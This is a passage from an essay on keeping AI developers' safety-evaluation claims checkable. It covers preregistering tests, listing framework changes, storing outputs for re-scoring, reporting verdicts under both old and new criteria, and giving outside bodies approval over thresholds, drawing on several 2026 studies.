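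A harder problem is that developers could comply without informing readers. A developer could publish a redline that buries three important edits among hundreds of trivial ones, or describe a weakening as a clarification. Anthropic published a redline of its 2025 footnote on insiders but called the revision minor. Under Zhu's proposal, it would have had to state that the standard now covered fewer kinds of insider. Companies and regulators would sometimes disagree about which changes are material, as Zhu's coders did, and an honest company might leave something out.

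Companies might also write vaguer frameworks so that they have fewer changes to list later. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause. A framework made up entirely of such phrases could have a silent revision rate of zero and still commit the company to almost nothing. A duty to list changes would therefore work better alongside minimum standards for what a framework must contain.

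Even so, the duty seems worth the burden, mainly because it would let others challenge an omission. At present, a company that leaves a weakened safeguard out of its announcement has usually said nothing false. If it had to publish a complete list of changes, the same omission would make the list false, and under California's law a materially misleading statement about how a company manages catastrophic risk can be illegal. The good-faith exception should protect a company that made an honest mistake.

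The list would still cover only the text of the framework. A developer could replace the judge that scores a test, or change the pass mark for a single evaluation, without editing the framework.

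## Ways to keep earlier claims checkable

Readers need records of the tests themselves to detect a replaced judge or a changed pass mark, and some of those records must be made before the results exist.

### Preregistering a safety test

Preregistration means making a dated public record of the tests, the scoring and the decision rule before any results exist. Medical researchers use trial registries for this, and AI developers can file a plan with a general registry such as the Open Science Framework.

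Take the developer with 200 questions about laboratory troubleshooting and a danger threshold of 60%. Its plan would need at least these entries:

| What the plan fixes | Example entry | What the developer could otherwise do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The exact version and the dates of testing | Test several versions and report the most reassuring |
| Prompts and settings | The full instructions, the tools, the length limit and five attempts per question | Lower the score by testing with a short limit |
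| Scoring | The judge's version and instructions, and how it treats refusals | Switch to a judge that misses more correct answers |
| Exclusions | Rerun every crashed attempt once, whatever the score | Look for crashes only when the score is high |
| Threshold and decision rule | At 60% or more, add filters and tighter security before release | Raise the threshold to 70% |
| Earlier knowledge | The last model scored 48%, and staff have tried ten questions on this one | Present a result-informed plan as a blind one |

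Most of these entries follow a template from Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Vaccaro wants the exact prompts recorded because small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour, and the access date because a company can change a model without changing its name. To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro used 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other settings to test whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have picked three models that all seemed to show it and called the finding robust.

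The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because nothing else limits how many versions a researcher tries. Publishing the code afterwards can't replace it, because the code shows only the version the researcher kept. A developer could still run the test in private and register the plan later, so Vaccaro's template asks for a signed statement that data collection has not begun and a history of earlier trials. A developer could lie in both, but would then be making a specific false statement rather than just leaving something out.

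Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes preregistration for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Besides the types of harm, the sampling and the decision rule, Kaur wants developers to state the lowest rate of harm they aim to detect. If a model responds harmfully to a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent prompts is:

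(1 − p)^n

With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.5% if the true failure rate is one in 100, but 59% if it is one in 1,000. A clean result is therefore good evidence against the higher rate and very weak evidence against the lower one. A developer that names no rate beforehand can decide afterwards that the rate it ruled out was the one that mattered.

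The plan also has to define what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reported four failures among 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If between one and five responses failed for each of the four prompts, the failure rate per response was between 0.2% and 1.2%. Under a 1% limit, the model would fail if each prompt counted as a trial but might pass if each response did.

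Developers have good reason to keep questions about weapons secret, but they can still register them by publishing a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. Any edit to the file produces a different code. Jiang published the hash of a file of predictions about the robot benchmark VLA-Arena, so anyone who later receives the file can check that it is the original. A developer could do the same with a confidential test plan and show the plan to an auditor. But the developer could also register hashes of several plans and reveal only the convenient one, so the auditor would need to see every registered plan.

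### A preregistered study and its deviations

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how preregistration works in practice and what goes wrong. Gringras tested whether models still behave safely inside a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent or a larger system. The study compared six models run directly with the same models in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately, and combines the answers. Four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether the model refuses the right requests. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers.

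Before collecting data, Gringras registered that a scaffold would count as equivalent to direct use if the 90% confidence interval for the change in the share of safe answers stayed within ±2 percentage points. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered that share by 0.8 points, with intervals from −1.19 to −0.30 and from −1.37 to −0.28, so both passed. Both would have failed with a margin of ±1 point. Both drops were also statistically significant, so without a registered margin Gringras could have reported the same numbers as harm or as no practical difference.

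Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points. Part of this drop probably comes from the test itself, because three of the benchmarks are multiple choice and the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it split up a question. When Gringras put the options back on two of the benchmarks, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, and Llama 4 recovered none.

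Preregistration kept the criterion fixed, but the registered margin applied to averages, which concealed large differences and were not a good guide to any particular model. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average across models changed by only 0.4. When Gringras compared each scaffold with direct use on each benchmark separately, only four of the 12 comparisons met the margin.

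Gringras had also registered an AI judge to decide whether models refused requests, but an earlier version of the paper used a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. The two methods agreed poorly, at 0.35 where 1 would be perfect. Gringras later re-scored the answers with the registered judge and compared the results for five exploratory findings, which were separate from the main registered hypotheses. Four had depended on the phrase search to some degree. An apparent 14.2-point softening of DeepSeek's boundaries became a 3.6-point change in the opposite direction, and the rate at which scaffolds seemed to leak information between steps fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. The fifth finding, a drop in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce, stayed about the same, at 13.7 points instead of 15.3.

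Gringras used the wrong scorer despite the registration, but the registration showed that this was a departure and which scorer to return to. The registration does not prove that the AI judge was right. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same label in about 95% of the cases compared, while GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately on a much smaller sample. Gringras acknowledges that blinded human marking would be a stronger check.

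The paper lists nine departures from the plan, four of which Gringras has since corrected. The remaining differences include a sixth model, a different statistical method and a configuration error that halved the length limit for scaffolded answers. The most serious change was to the sycophancy test. Its registered questions turned out to be factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses a common technical component, so Gringras replaced them with real sycophancy questions in an addendum.

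This change resembles endpoint switching, and it may not have been blind, because some data collection had already begun. But readers can see that the old questions did not measure sycophancy, and Gringras also published the results from those questions as a check on whether scaffolds disturb factual recall. In a second registered experiment, Gringras reused questions from the main study although the plan called for new ones, and did not run the planned statistical tests, so the paper calls those results descriptive. Few system cards give readers enough information to adjust for changes like these.

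### Records that allow re-scoring

A plan shows what a developer intended to do. To check what the developer did, or to apply a corrected rule to an old claim, others need the outputs and the exact version of everything used to score them.

Jiang's version cards for robot tests would record the versions of the scoring code and simulator, the starting conditions, and the random seeds. Jiang also wants leaderboard operators to log every run with the result of each safety check, so that they can apply a new rule without running the robots again. The equivalent for a language model is a file with every full answer, every mark, and the judge's version and instructions. Researchers could use such records to detect an unannounced change of judge, as well as simpler mistakes. Gringras, for example, found that 2,000 answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro had come from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and excluded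 them.

The saved details have to be complete. Gringras saved both the second judge's labels and the requests sent to it, but did not store an identifier linking each label to its request, so for 905 labels, more than one request could have been the source.

Test software could also carry a comparability label indicating that scores are unchanged, that users should re-score stored outputs, or that they need to run the models again. The VLA-Arena repair would have needed one of the last two, but its "non-breaking" label did not indicate whether scores had changed. Maintainers may not realise that a revision affects scores, so they should run both versions of the software on a fixed set of stored outputs before choosing a label. Jiang recommends a similar automatic check, which runs the motionless robot through the test after every change to the code.

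When many organisations publish scores, someone also has to keep track of which ones can be compared. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines information about benchmarks, models and individual test runs in one public record that identifies the specific test behind each score. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH can be traced to a particular 500-question version, a subset of advanced problems and a scoring rule. This helps readers spot comparisons between scores that share a benchmark name but come from different tests.

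So far, the cards mostly show gaps in reporting. They cover 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lack at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% limit about half the time. Reuel and colleagues leave pre-test commitments to preregistration systems, so even a complete card may not show whether the developer chose its threshold after seeing the score.

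### Publishing both verdicts

A developer that changes a criterion can use dual reporting, which means publishing each verdict under both the old and new criteria for a transition period. This shows which safety claims the change would reverse, whereas bridging shows how scores on two versions of a test relate.

Suppose the developer replaces its 200 questions with a set of practical laboratory tasks and moves its threshold from 60% to 40%, because the tasks are harder. For six months it publishes both verdicts on three models:

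| Model | Old test (threshold 60%) | New test (threshold 40%) | Effect of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, on sale | 48%, under | 22%, under | None |
| B, on sale | 57%, under | 44%, over | Overturns the claim that B is below the threshold |
| C, awaiting release | 66%, over | 35%, under | Lets C go on sale without extra safeguards |

If the developer published only the new verdict on C, the result would look like an ordinary pass. If it publishes both verdicts, readers can see that the release depends on the change and can ask for a better explanation than they would need for A. The table also makes it hard for the developer to apply the new test to C while leaving its old claim about B in place.

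During the transition, the developer could require a model to pass both the old and new tests before treating it as safe. With two independent tests like the earlier 20-task one, the risk of wrongly clearing a model that can solve 60% of hacking tasks falls from 13% to under 2%. False alarms would become more common, because a model that can solve only 40% of the tasks would pass both tests 57% of the time, compared with 76% for one. If the old test was broken, like the robot benchmark that penalised success, the developer should publish its result but ignore it when deciding on safeguards.

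Dual reporting also works for thresholds written in words. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic could also have said whether its July models met the entry-level researcher test it dropped in February. This would have required another difficult judgement, but its staff had already collected much of the relevant evidence.

The transition can end once every model still on sale has a verdict under the new criterion. Until then, the developer has to put as much effort into the old test as into the new one. Putting less effort into the old test would lower its score and make the two verdicts appear to agree.

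### Giving the criterion to someone else

All of these records are more convincing if the developer does not control them. A public registry holds only the date and text of a plan, but that is enough to expose a later edit. Kaur also proposes that independent bodies keep secret test sets under controlled access, so that a developer could not train its model on the questions or drop the inconvenient ones. Independent evaluators would also judge whether a test is large and varied enough to support the developer's claim.

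Anthropic's policy provides weaker outside control. Anthropic gives external reviewers its Risk Reports with only legally necessary redactions and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers assess the reasoning and the redactions, and may publish their disagreements. Anthropic must arrange a full review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review.

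These reviewers can criticise a verdict, but they do not control the criterion behind it. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, but only has to consult the trust about changes to the policy itself. Anthropic could give an outside body the power to approve changes to thresholds and important tests. Ideally, its members would not have seen the scores, as with the committee Evans suggests for clinical trials. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic favours letting third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, probably through regulation.

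Outside approval would slow developers down, which could be dangerous if they had just discovered a new risk. A simple remedy is to let stricter criteria take effect immediately and make looser ones wait for approval. Someone would still have to decide which kind a change is, which can be difficult. For example, removing broken questions while keeping the same percentage threshold makes a test stricter without appearing to. The approving body must also be independent enough to refuse changes. Anthropic's rules for reviewers exclude organisations with a financial stake in the company and warn against those that depend entirely on AI developers for their revenue. The same rules would suit the approving body.

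### Whether fixed plans go stale

The main objection to fixing tests in advance comes from Anthropic, which did so under its first policy and stopped in October 2024. Anthropic found that its best tests changed too often for board approval, and argued that predefined tests can miss emerging risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. In July 2026 it still thought AI was developing too fast for the company to specify which tests would determine whether a model had crossed a threshold.

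This is a strong argument against a fixed plan, but a developer can revise a plan and keep most of its value by dating the change, explaining it and making it before anyone knows the results. Vaccaro accepts departures that researchers disclose and justify, and also suggests writing some changes into the plan from the start. For example, researchers could commit to using harder questions from a reserve set if accuracy in a trial run exceeds 90%. Similarly, a developer could name the next test and its threshold before the current one saturates.

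In an audit of VLA-Arena, Jiang locked nine versions of the plan in 20 days. Each revision recorded what Jiang had already seen and why the plan had changed. One revision, made after the main results and labelled post hoc, set stricter rules for how strongly to word the conclusions, which weakened the headline claim. Later the same morning, Jiang locked a plan to test the claim on new runs. The last version dates from 00:28 on 8 November, and its first test run began one minute later. Jiang explains less about the decision to replace human annotators with copies of Claude, attributing it only to a "decision of the study lead".

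To deal with emerging risks, a developer can run any additional tests and act on alarming results, but it should not use an unplanned test to clear a model that has failed the planned one. Extra tests that can only count against a model may cause false alarms but can't raise the chance of wrongly clearing it. If the planned test proves too strict, the developer can publish the failure, explain the problem and test again under a new plan.

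Anthropic now prefers an overall argument to a fixed set of tests, but it could still preregister parts of that argument. Before surveying 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, it could have written down how many worrying answers would be too many and committed to following up with either everyone or a random sample. Such a plan would have had little time to become outdated between writing the questions and reading the answers.

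The hardest condition to meet is that nobody knows the results when the plan is written, because staff can often guess a new model's scores from those of the last one. A developer could write its first plan before training begins, when such guesses are least reliable, and log every revision with the scores that staff had seen by then. Readers could then give less weight to a threshold raised a week after a trial run than to one set months earlier.
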